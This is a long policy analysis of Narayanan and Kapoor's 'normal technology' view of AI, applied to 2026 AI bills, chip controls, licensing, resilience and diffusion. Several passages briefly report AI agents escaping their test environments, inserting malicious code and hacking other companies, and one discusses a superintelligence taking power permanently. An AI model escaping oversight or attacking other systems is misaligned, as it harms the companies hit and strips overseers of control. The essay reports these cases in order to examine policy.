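AI companies benefit more from claiming to be in a race than from predicting when AGI will arrive, because a forecast of AGI by 2027 can be publicly proven wrong, whereas they can always say a rival is catching up. They can also use the race to justify nearly any request, from chip controls to deregulation. If policymakers accepted the race claim uncritically, the resulting mistakes would persist even after every official had stopped expecting AGI soon.

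*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blurs the distinction between helping American companies and acting on a belief about AGI. It accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of using investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead in a "race to create AGI". Both administrations did help American companies, but officials might do that to increase exports or equip the armed forces, so the help alone doesn't show what they believed about AGI.

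### Advisers who rejected imminent AGI

The Trump administration is the best evidence that officials don't simply adopt developers' timelines. It had at least as many ties to the industry as Biden's, yet its adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "effectively proven wrong", a view he can't have taken from Altman or Amodei.

But Krishnan himself comes from the industry. He is a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned against AI regulation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael Kratsios, another senior Trump appointee on AI, was a managing director at Scale AI.

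Sacks is a less certain example of dissent than Krishnan. We can't infer when he expects AGI from his goal of spreading American technology. Marcus, writing in March 2025, imagined that Sacks thought it was imminent.

Doubts about AGI can serve a company's commercial interests as much as belief in it. If AGI is close, the case for keeping advanced chips from China looks stronger, as Anthropic has argued. If it is far off, the United States may do better to sell its chips widely, as Nvidia wants. Krishnan's view therefore needs the same scrutiny as Amodei's. It was also premature to call forecasts of imminent AGI "proven wrong", because many of them named 2027 or later, and nobody can refute those until the date has passed.

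Developers and chip makers disagree about AGI and about what governments should do. Officials in both administrations could therefore choose among several industry views, and each administration chose one that fitted its policy, so it is too simple to say that officials believed the developers. A minister who has heard from only one company may mistake its position for the whole industry's.

### Can governments check for themselves?

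One remedy is for governments to test the models. Britain and the United States both set up institutes to do this, and Marcus counts them as further evidence that officials believed AGI was imminent. He has a point about some of the people who created them, but testing can also show a government when a developer is exaggerating.

Tests can show what a model does today and, if repeated, how fast models are improving, but they cannot show when AGI will arrive. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation also sees only what companies agree to show it. Even so, Britain's institute has been more careful than many chief executives, as the caveats in its November 2026 warning to the prime minister showed.

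The European Commission was still relying on chief executives in September 2026, although their message had changed. In her State of the Union speech, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she argued (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

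The sourcing was somewhat better this time. Von der Leyen also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and outsiders can investigate these. A company that asks for a slowdown is more believable because it seems to be arguing against its own interest, although a company already ahead might benefit if everyone slowed down.

The EU then decided to bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities can help them set a safer pace, as Stanciuc reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). This is a modest step that would do little harm if the executives turn out to be wrong.

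Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed the speech's directness but said that Brussels still lacked independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Von der Leyen proposed working with Britain, Canada and others on evaluating models and early warning. That may be the Commission's quickest way to get evidence from someone other than the companies it regulates, because Britain already has an institute that tests models.

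## Which government measures would this view drop?

Narayanan and Kapoor would drop most measures meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build or release models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They call this nonproliferation, a term taken from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They object much less to chip export controls and voluntary testing. Their fullest test for judging such measures dates from May 2026, before the year's main AI bills, so applying it to those bills takes some inference.

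### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation makes most sense if AI might become a superintelligence that nobody can control, because a government could closely watch a handful of developers but not thousands. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the policy might even be necessary in that case. They reject it because they don't expect that kind of AI and think the policy would fail anyway.

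One reason is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods in full, and a state or a rich company can afford even the most expensive training. Stopping them all would take unprecedented international cooperation. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, and see no physical input to AI as hard to get around.

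That contrast is too sharp, because training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, has a top tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Roughly five companies qualify, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by the Canary Institute. So money and chips limit who can train a leading model, even if know-how doesn't. But a lack of them doesn't prevent anyone from copying a model once its weights, the numbers that training produces, have leaked.

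Narayanan and Kapoor also expect enforcement to become harsher. Criminals can ignore a licence requirement, so governments would have to monitor the data centres where developers train models. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor more data centres.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) illustrates the problem. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the regulator may raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover them. The Canary Institute wants the regulator to be able to lower the threshold. But then the law would cover smaller and smaller developers, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

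Restrictions could also make the AI market more concentrated. If thousands of products run on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study leading models closely enough to make them safer. The risk of concentration is a strong objection to banning open-weight models, which are the main alternative to renting a model from a large company. It is a weaker objection to safety tests that apply only to the largest developers, because those companies already dominate the market.

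Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends entirely on keeping powerful models away from attackers. One leak, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could make it fail. The damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences.

However, a government could restrict access and build other defences at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions are politically tempting because they mostly burden AI companies and a president can impose them alone, while other defences need money and cooperation from many agencies. That is plausible, but they don't show that restrictions cause governments to neglect other defences. By their own account, governments were underinvesting in protection against pandemics and other disasters long before anyone proposed to restrict AI.

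Restricting access to a dangerous capability can also be worthwhile even if the restriction eventually fails. Patients benefit if it keeps the capability from most attackers while hospitals fix their software. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They accept that restricting access may help "in the short run" and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The remaining dispute is over how much time a restriction gains, whether defenders would use that time, and how much freedom people would lose.

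### What makes a measure "extraordinary"?

Kapoor and Narayanan devised their test in reply to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. Thompson did not define the word, so they did. They look for three features:

- **Precaution.** The measure restricts people because of harm that officials expect, rather than harm that has already happened.
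- **Restrictions on people not directly responsible.** For example, the measure limits a company because a criminal might misuse its product, which also deprives everyone else of the product.
- **Bypassing normal lawmaking.** The government acts through an emergency declaration or an executive order instead of a law.

A measure with one of these features can still be justified, but the case for it must be stronger with each additional feature, and also if a less restrictive measure would reduce the same risk.

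The test is based on a principle in their 2025 essay, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence requirement based on fear of superintelligence would violate that principle, but spending public money on defences would not. They don't think officials can settle the matter by estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base an estimate on. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

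The test largely leaves out how bad the harm might be. Most people would want a government to act on weaker evidence to prevent a pandemic than to prevent a fraud, yet both actions would count as precautionary. Supporters of restrictions could agree that all three features are drawbacks and still think the danger outweighs them.

### Chip controls and voluntary testing

Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position on chip controls, at least in tone. In their 2025 essay, they listed export controls on hardware as an example of nonproliferation, which they said policymakers should reject. In 2026 they called the chip controls "a modest intervention", since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods, and said reasonable people could disagree about where to draw the line.

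"AI as Normal Technology" does not endorse chip controls. It argues that they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because people can download open-weight models or pay to use the leading ones online. Its position seems to be that the controls have few drawbacks but achieve little.

The critique's own test doesn't fully explain why the burden of chip controls is low. The controls are precautionary, and they restrict American chip makers and ordinary Chinese businesses that have harmed nobody. They seem modest mainly because they are familiar. Supporters of AI licensing can also appeal to familiarity, since governments have licensed medicines and aircraft for decades.

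Voluntary testing is an easier case. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan placed a rumoured executive order, under which companies would agree to tests before releasing new models, "relatively low on the scale". A few days before 4 June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

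The government then went further. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a proposal to require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Kapoor and Narayanan had warned of such a slippery slope and asked supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. Events in the six months after their warning fit it fairly well. But several AI systems escaped their developers' control that summer, and officials may have become stricter because of this new evidence.

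The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a middle course between voluntary testing and a veto. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The institute worried that the rule would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's test, this framework would probably rank just above voluntary testing, because every developer must take part but none needs permission to release a model.

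### Approval before release

Two bills from late 2026 would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

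In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected licences to build or distribute powerful AI, so they would almost certainly oppose the MONITOR Act's central rule. Their practical objection is that risks are hard to identify before people start using a system. An official deciding whether to approve a general-purpose model would have to guess what millions of people might do with it.

The bills' supporters see these measures as ordinary regulation. Schiff's office called his rules "commonsense regulations" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself,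 and AI shouldn't be the exception."

They are right that laws Congress debates and passes don't bypass normal lawmaking, and members have been doing ordinary legislative work. The FRONTIER Act, for example, began in June as part of a 269-page draft. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass that draft as written, but that a similar bill with somewhat stronger federal powers and less interference with state laws would be "an excellent first step". Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter, revised bill. One of them, Scott Peters, credited advice from researchers and civil society groups in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

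The objection that the bills are precautionary has also weakened since May. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes". Jacobs mentioned models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. These incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes the bills are meant to prevent, so the bills are still partly precautionary, but the problem they address is no longer purely hypothetical.

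The incidents matter even more for deciding who is responsible. When a criminal misuses a model, its developer is a third party, and Kapoor and Narayanan can object to restricting the developer for someone else's crime. But when a model escapes from its developer's own tests and attacks another company, there may be no criminal, and the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. Their argument against restricting people who aren't directly responsible applies to misuse but has little force against rules meant to prevent accidents.

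For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor might accept the part of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. In 2025 they wrote that liability suits AI better than precaution does, though it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. They would probably object to the part that would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into building them. But they treat AI that improves itself as a possible exception to their general view, so this objection isn't certain.

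Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all approval rules. They cite American oversight of medical devices as one way society limits dangerous uses of AI, and they say that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. So the disagreement is largely about what officials should approve. A regulator can test a diagnostic tool for its specific purpose, but a general-purpose model has countless uses. Supporters of the bills can answer that evaluators need to check only for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

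### The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act shows how a government could regulate leading developers without licensing their models. The July version licenses independent auditors instead. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire someone to check each year that they follow it. The largest must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

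The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

Most of this is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they favour transparency, audits and incident reporting. But the bill's safety standard conflicts with their reasoning. Auditors have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate those probabilities well enough to base policy on them.

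The commerce secretary would also gain emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case. The company could also be fined up to $10 million for each day of a violation.

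An order that shuts down a model before it does harm is precautionary. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, such an order would be the only way under the bill for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. The bill could therefore make extraordinary action rarer by replacing the president's discretion with a procedure that a company can challenge. Kapoor and Narayanan would have reason to prefer that to the current arrangement.

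Trahan later revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three main proposals they compare, because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably find it the easiest of the three to accept.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than any of these bills. Their proposal would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

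*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to common definitions of AGI than to AI far beyond human ability. Some well-informed people thought in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI, so a court might decide that the ban covered products already on sale.

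Narayanan and Kapoor would very likely oppose a pause in AI development. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they wrote in 2025 that drastic measures based on fear of it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. A pause would also stop work by developers who had done nothing wrong.

Sanders and Casar's best reply is that some mistakes can't be undone. Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible if society can recover from the first disaster and learn from it, but that might be impossible if a superintelligence could permanently take power from people. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore depends heavily on their belief that people will be able to keep advanced AI under control.

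The proposal also shows a limit of the three-feature test. If Congress passed the ban, the ban would have the same features as the MONITOR Act, since both are precautionary and restrict people who aren't responsible for any harm. Yet a ban takes away far more freedom than an approval rule. Officials can use the test to identify which kinds of objection apply to a measure, but they still have to judge how serious each one is.

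### A state AGI programme

Kapoor and Narayanan's test barely applies to the "Manhattan Project-like" programme that a congressional commission recommended in 2024, because Congress would pay companies to build AGI, which restricts few people and follows the normal process. The better reason to drop the programme is their argument that AGI has no recognisable finish line and that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first.

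Nationalising AI companies is different, because the state would take control of businesses that may have done nothing wrong. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would direct a federal testing programme to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. Studying nationalisation restricts nobody, but carrying it out before any harm had occurred would be precautionary. It would also concentrate control of AI, which is one of the main dangers Narayanan and Kapoor see in nonproliferation.

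### Emergency executive powers

Executive orders against particular companies are the clearest cases of extraordinary intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk as a "concerning" example of government control over AI. They also describe the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents wide powers over industry, as a tempting way to act without Congress.

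The later order that made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seems to have all three features. It came from the executive branch and restricted all of these users because of what some might do, though most had presumably done nothing wrong. Its advantage was speed, which matters if a danger is real and Congress would need months to act. A law like the FRONTIER Act could keep much of that speed while limiting how long an order lasts.

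A president can also use executive power to impose rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Kapoor and Narayanan say both sides of the debate want auditing, but the next administration could drop a requirement imposed this way.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses lawmaking? | Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict |
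|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Yes | No | Partly, if by executive order | Low on the scale (stated) |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Modest, but not very effective (stated) |
| Ban on open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Drop (stated) |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Partly | Partly | No | Keep most of it (inferred) |
| MONITOR Act | Partly | Yes, for misuse | No | Drop the approval rule (inferred from their rejection of licences) |
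| SAFE AI Act draft | Partly | Yes, for misuse | No | Drop approval, perhaps keep liability (inferred) |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No | Drop (inferred) |
| State-funded AGI programme | No | Mostly not | No | Drop for other reasons (inferred) |
| Anthropic's supply chain designation | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Concerning (stated) |

### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the American government's past attempt to restrict encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police, so it limited exports, proposed that every product give officials a secret way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of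 online banking and shopping.

The comparison with encryption works well for open-weight models. Once a model is public, anyone can copy it, and a ban would mostly stop law-abiding people from using it. The comparison works much less well for models that a company runs on its own computers. Anthropic could disable its two models within hours, but nobody could have recalled encryption code from everyone who had a copy. A leading model is also much larger than encryption code, and few organisations could afford to build one from scratch.

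The dangers also differ, because encryption helped criminals mainly by hiding what they did, while an AI model may be able to carry out an attack itself. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the history is mixed. After terrorists began using dynamite, for example, Americans came to accept more surveillance by the FBI.

Their other example is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about how to make bombs. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

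This example supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about overbroad restrictions, but it also supports the people now writing AI bills. Congress narrowed a sweeping ban into a much more limited law through the normal process that Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar limit in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

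## Which measures would it keep or add?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better able to withstand harm from AI, and to help people and organisations put AI to good use. Narayanan summarised this to the World Bank as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Most of the individual measures are hard to object to. But they need money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the American government is good at providing.

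### Four kinds of resilience

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and a society has to build that capacity before the harm occurs. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish harms from shocks, such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden improvement in what attackers can do. A shock doesn't have to cause harm. For example, a resilient hospital would patch its software before criminals got a better hacking tool and could keep treating patients if an attack succeeded anyway.

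They sort resilience policies into four categories:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens. For example, a government could tax AI companies and spend the money on journalism.
- Building the technical and institutional capacity that other defences depend on, for example by hiring more people into government who understand AI.
- Setting up defences that would help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems for new dangers.
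- Spreading AI, and the power to regulate it, more widely. For example, a government could encourage developers to release open-weight models so that more defenders can use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the policies on democracy, capacity and general defences as "no regret", because these would help even if their view of AI were wrong. They hope people who expect superintelligence will support these policies too.

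Spreading AI more widely is the exception. If AI is normal technology, this would help, because defenders would have good tools and would not all depend on the same flawed model. But if somebody built a superintelligence that people could not control, a government would want to find and shut down every copy, and open-weight releases would make that nearly impossible. Competition could also push developers to skip safety checks, and with several regulators, a company might look for the most lenient one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

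Some of these policies are easier to reverse than others. A legislature can later merge two regulators, for example. Open releases of the most capable models deserve more caution than the rest of the category, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The "no regret" label is also a little overstated. One of the general defences is to encourage defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI. If future AI were hard to control, adopting it this way would give it access to the systems that protect everyone else. The policy is probably still worthwhile, since attackers will use AI regardless, but someone who fears superintelligence could reasonably regret it.

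In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mostly about catastrophes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience is important for dealing with more diffuse risks. They also propose stronger social safety nets, which would help someone who lost a job to AI whether the wider change took three years or thirty.

### Finding out what AI is doing

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. In 2025 they noted how little anyone knew about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists don't hear about or don't consider newsworthy.

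Several measures would help fill such gaps. Transparency rules make developers disclose information such as how they test their models. Incident-reporting rules make companies tell an authority when something goes wrong, which lets officials notice patterns that no single company would see. Whistleblower protection lets employees report a danger without losing their jobs. Under a safe harbour, companies can't sue outside researchers or close their accounts for looking for flaws in good faith. Governments can also monitor how people use AI, for example through surveys.

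Narayanan and Kapoor also want more public money for research on what happens after a model's release, including studies that researchers with opposing views design together. They would judge every AI policy partly by its effect on the evidence. This test doesn't always favour the policies they like. Open-weight models make it easier for outsiders to study AI, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can more easily see what people do with it.

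Better evidence could settle smaller disputes, such as whether criminals get more help from AI than from an ordinary web search. It won't settle the dispute over superintelligence, because past incidents can't show officials how a much more capable system would behave.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, although both sides of the debate support these measures. The White House has since required outside audits, but the main bills on these measures in Congress had not become law by early December.

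California has done more. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents, and it protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law does not, however, offer outside researchers a safe harbour. New York's governor signed a similar law on safety plans and incident reports in December 2025. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025.

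California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests. The later law's passage supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people who disagree about AI's dangers can agree on disclosure more easily than on restrictions. It also shows that ordinary lawmaking can work, at least in a state whose legislature is less gridlocked than Congress.

Governments can also make their own evidence less reliable. Since the Census Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence", researchers can't be sure whether answers change because firms are acting differently or because they understand the question differently.

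### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

The case for promoting diffusion draws heavily on Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. Ding argues that a country gains more power from using a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first. In his 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations. He said China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread them.

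One of his historical cases is the chemical industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead of the United States in invention. According to Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, the United States overcame this disadvantage by training more chemical engineers, who could apply European breakthroughs in many industries. For AI, the lesson would be to train people who can apply it in hospitals, factories and offices, as well as the few who can build leading models.

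The lesson for AI is less certain than the history. Chemical engineers were scarce and took years to train. If AI can do much of the work of adapting itself to a new industry, a shortage of skilled people will matter less and inventing the best model will matter more. Someone who expects AGI soon would say that AI differs from chemistry in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the unwritten knowledge and reorganisation still have to come from the people in each industry.

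Ding applied his argument to AI policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He wrote that national security circles see competition with China as a sprint that the first country to introduce AGI will win within a few years. He thinks it will be more like a marathon to diffuse the technology, and wants a national strategy designed for that.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes Ding's model as a sprint to build a sufficiently advanced AI, followed by a marathon to adopt it. A government could therefore expect AGI soon and still invest in diffusion, since building the AI first would only give it a head start in adopting it.

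Jackson, who also writes for RAND, adds that countries should compete on net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. As an invented example, suppose one country gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents. A second country starts two years later and also gains 10 a year, but loses only 1 because it is better prepared. The second country would draw level six years after the first one started, and then pull ahead.

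Jackson expects accidents to be common. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every way failures will interact. AI agents add to the complexity and can act faster than people can respond. In a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

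This argument is useful for persuading people who care more about beating China than about safety, because it presents resilience as a national advantage. But Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and they show only that a careful country could overtake a faster one, not that it probably would. The result depends on how much damage accidents do. It also depends on the careful country suffering less of the damage from other countries' accidents, which may be hard to achieve if these spread through shared software.

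### What would governments pay for?

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article that Vandenbroeck reposted, makes a similar argument. It calls the contest with China a marathon and says that chasing AGI must not come at the expense of using existing AI. Its example is the modern combustion engine, which a German invented in 1876. The most prominent early leader in cars, however, was Ford, an American company whose main innovations were in production.

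*It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, uses the same industry to show that inventing a technology isn't enough to make it affordable and useful. French and German engineers gave Europe an early lead in cars. But Europe had few suitable roads, and companies such as Daimler made less than one car per worker, so cars stayed expensive and not very useful.

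Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for the complements of AI, which are things that become more valuable as people use more AI, such as training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. They think private companies will spend too little on training and data because everyone benefits, including competitors who paid nothing.

Prabhakar and Ramzanali (2025), who both worked on science policy in Biden's White House, describe three more specific projects in *America Needs Better AI Ambitions*.

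In medicine, an AI that could reliably predict whether a drug is safe and effective might shorten clinical trials, which take years. Pharmaceutical companies own much of the data needed to train such an AI, including results from failed trials, but rarely share it. Prabhakar and Ramzanali want the government to create ways for companies to share this data. They also want it to pay for the research and to test the resulting models thoroughly before regulators rely on them.

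In education, they want a federal seal of approval for AI tools that are safe, private and effective, because school districts struggle to judge companies' claims. An AI weather model can produce in a second or two a forecast that takes a traditional model an hour or two. But a badly wrong forecast could lead to deaths, so they want the government to test these models in a very wide range of conditions.

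These projects illustrate what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by working on bottlenecks. The AI exists or nearly does, but it still needs data, testing and trust, which a government can help supply.

The proposals fit together fairly well, though they come from people with different politics:

| Proposal | What government would fund | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute | AI literacy, worker training, open data, the grid, safety nets | Clearer liability; rules that fit particular tasks |
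| *Foreign Affairs* essay | Training for public employees, billions in procurement, computing for university researchers | Outdated government data systems |
| Schneider and Mittelsteadt | Flexible technical education, research on detecting AI output | Rules that slow adoption for little benefit |
| Prabhakar and Ramzanali | Medical, educational and weather AI | Sharing of drug data; a seal for school tools |
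| Jackson | Resilience and risk management, from firms to the national level | The goal, from speed to net benefits |

Some of the measures would remove or rewrite regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because reading a scanned form is much less dangerous than deciding a claim. But they argue that regulation can also promote diffusion. In 2000, the United States gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016, clear federal rules for small drones led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots.

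In 2023, Schneider and Mittelsteadt proposed going further on medical software. They favoured a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to approve the organisations that make such software instead of reviewing each product. That would suit products that change often. But hospitals would have learned little from an approval of Epic as a company about how well its sepsis tool worked on their own patients.

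### Using AI in government

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example of a government moving too fast is New York City's chatbot for businesses, which made headlines for telling them to break the law. The city evidently hadn't tested it enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise many of the uses of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending. Mistakes like these waste money and reduce trust in government.

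Adopting AI too slowly can also do harm. Tax and welfare rules are complicated, so people already ask commercial chatbots about them, and governments are far behind in offering a similar service. As a result, the public gets official-sounding advice from companies that are less accountable for it than governments would be. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who argues that American agencies have a "procedure fetish" and lose legitimacy when their attention to procedure makes them incompetent.

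The two dangers concern almost the same product. New York's chatbot explained rules to the public, a use of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments are too slow to adopt. Avoiding both mistakes therefore depends on whether the agency tests the tool on questions people really ask, corrects it when it is wrong, and gives them a person to turn to. An official can't avoid both by sorting uses of AI into safe and unsafe kinds.

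Even if an agency waits to adopt AI, its staff may start using it themselves. The US National Science Foundation's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* describes front-line practitioners adopting AI before their institutions do. Where that happens, nobody has decided which tools are acceptable or who checks the results. The workshop recommended helping institutions catch up and setting up a national consortium to train people who teach others about AI.

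The *Foreign Affairs* essay recommends training for public employees of all kinds, including on automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate an automated system is. It suggests that even mundane uses, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance or handling purchasing paperwork, could make large bureaucracies more efficient. Another hoped-for benefit is that companies will copy government successes. That may be optimistic, because the essay cites estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production, and nothing suggests that governments would do better than companies.

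### Can governments carry this out?

Kapoor and Narayanan, who support resilience, raised the most serious objection to it in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute: "The problem is we are not great at normal policymaking." To build resilience, a government has to pass laws, allocate money, get agencies to work together, set up early-warning systems and quickly share what it learns. In the United States, decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made all of this harder. Kapoor and Narayanan called the government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and the best recent effort on cybersecurity they mentioned was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

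In his World Bank slides, Narayanan wrote of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues sounded less confident, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Britain's extra £500 million is new money for resilience, while the United States has cut staff at agencies that would have to test AI drug models, judge school tools and supply data for weather forecasts. Prabhakar and Ramzanali reported in December 2025 that the health department had removed 20,000 employees, the Department of Education had shed half its staff, and the agency that collects much of the country's weather data had lost as many as 1,300 people. As former Biden officials, they have political reasons to criticise Trump, but staff numbers are easy to check.

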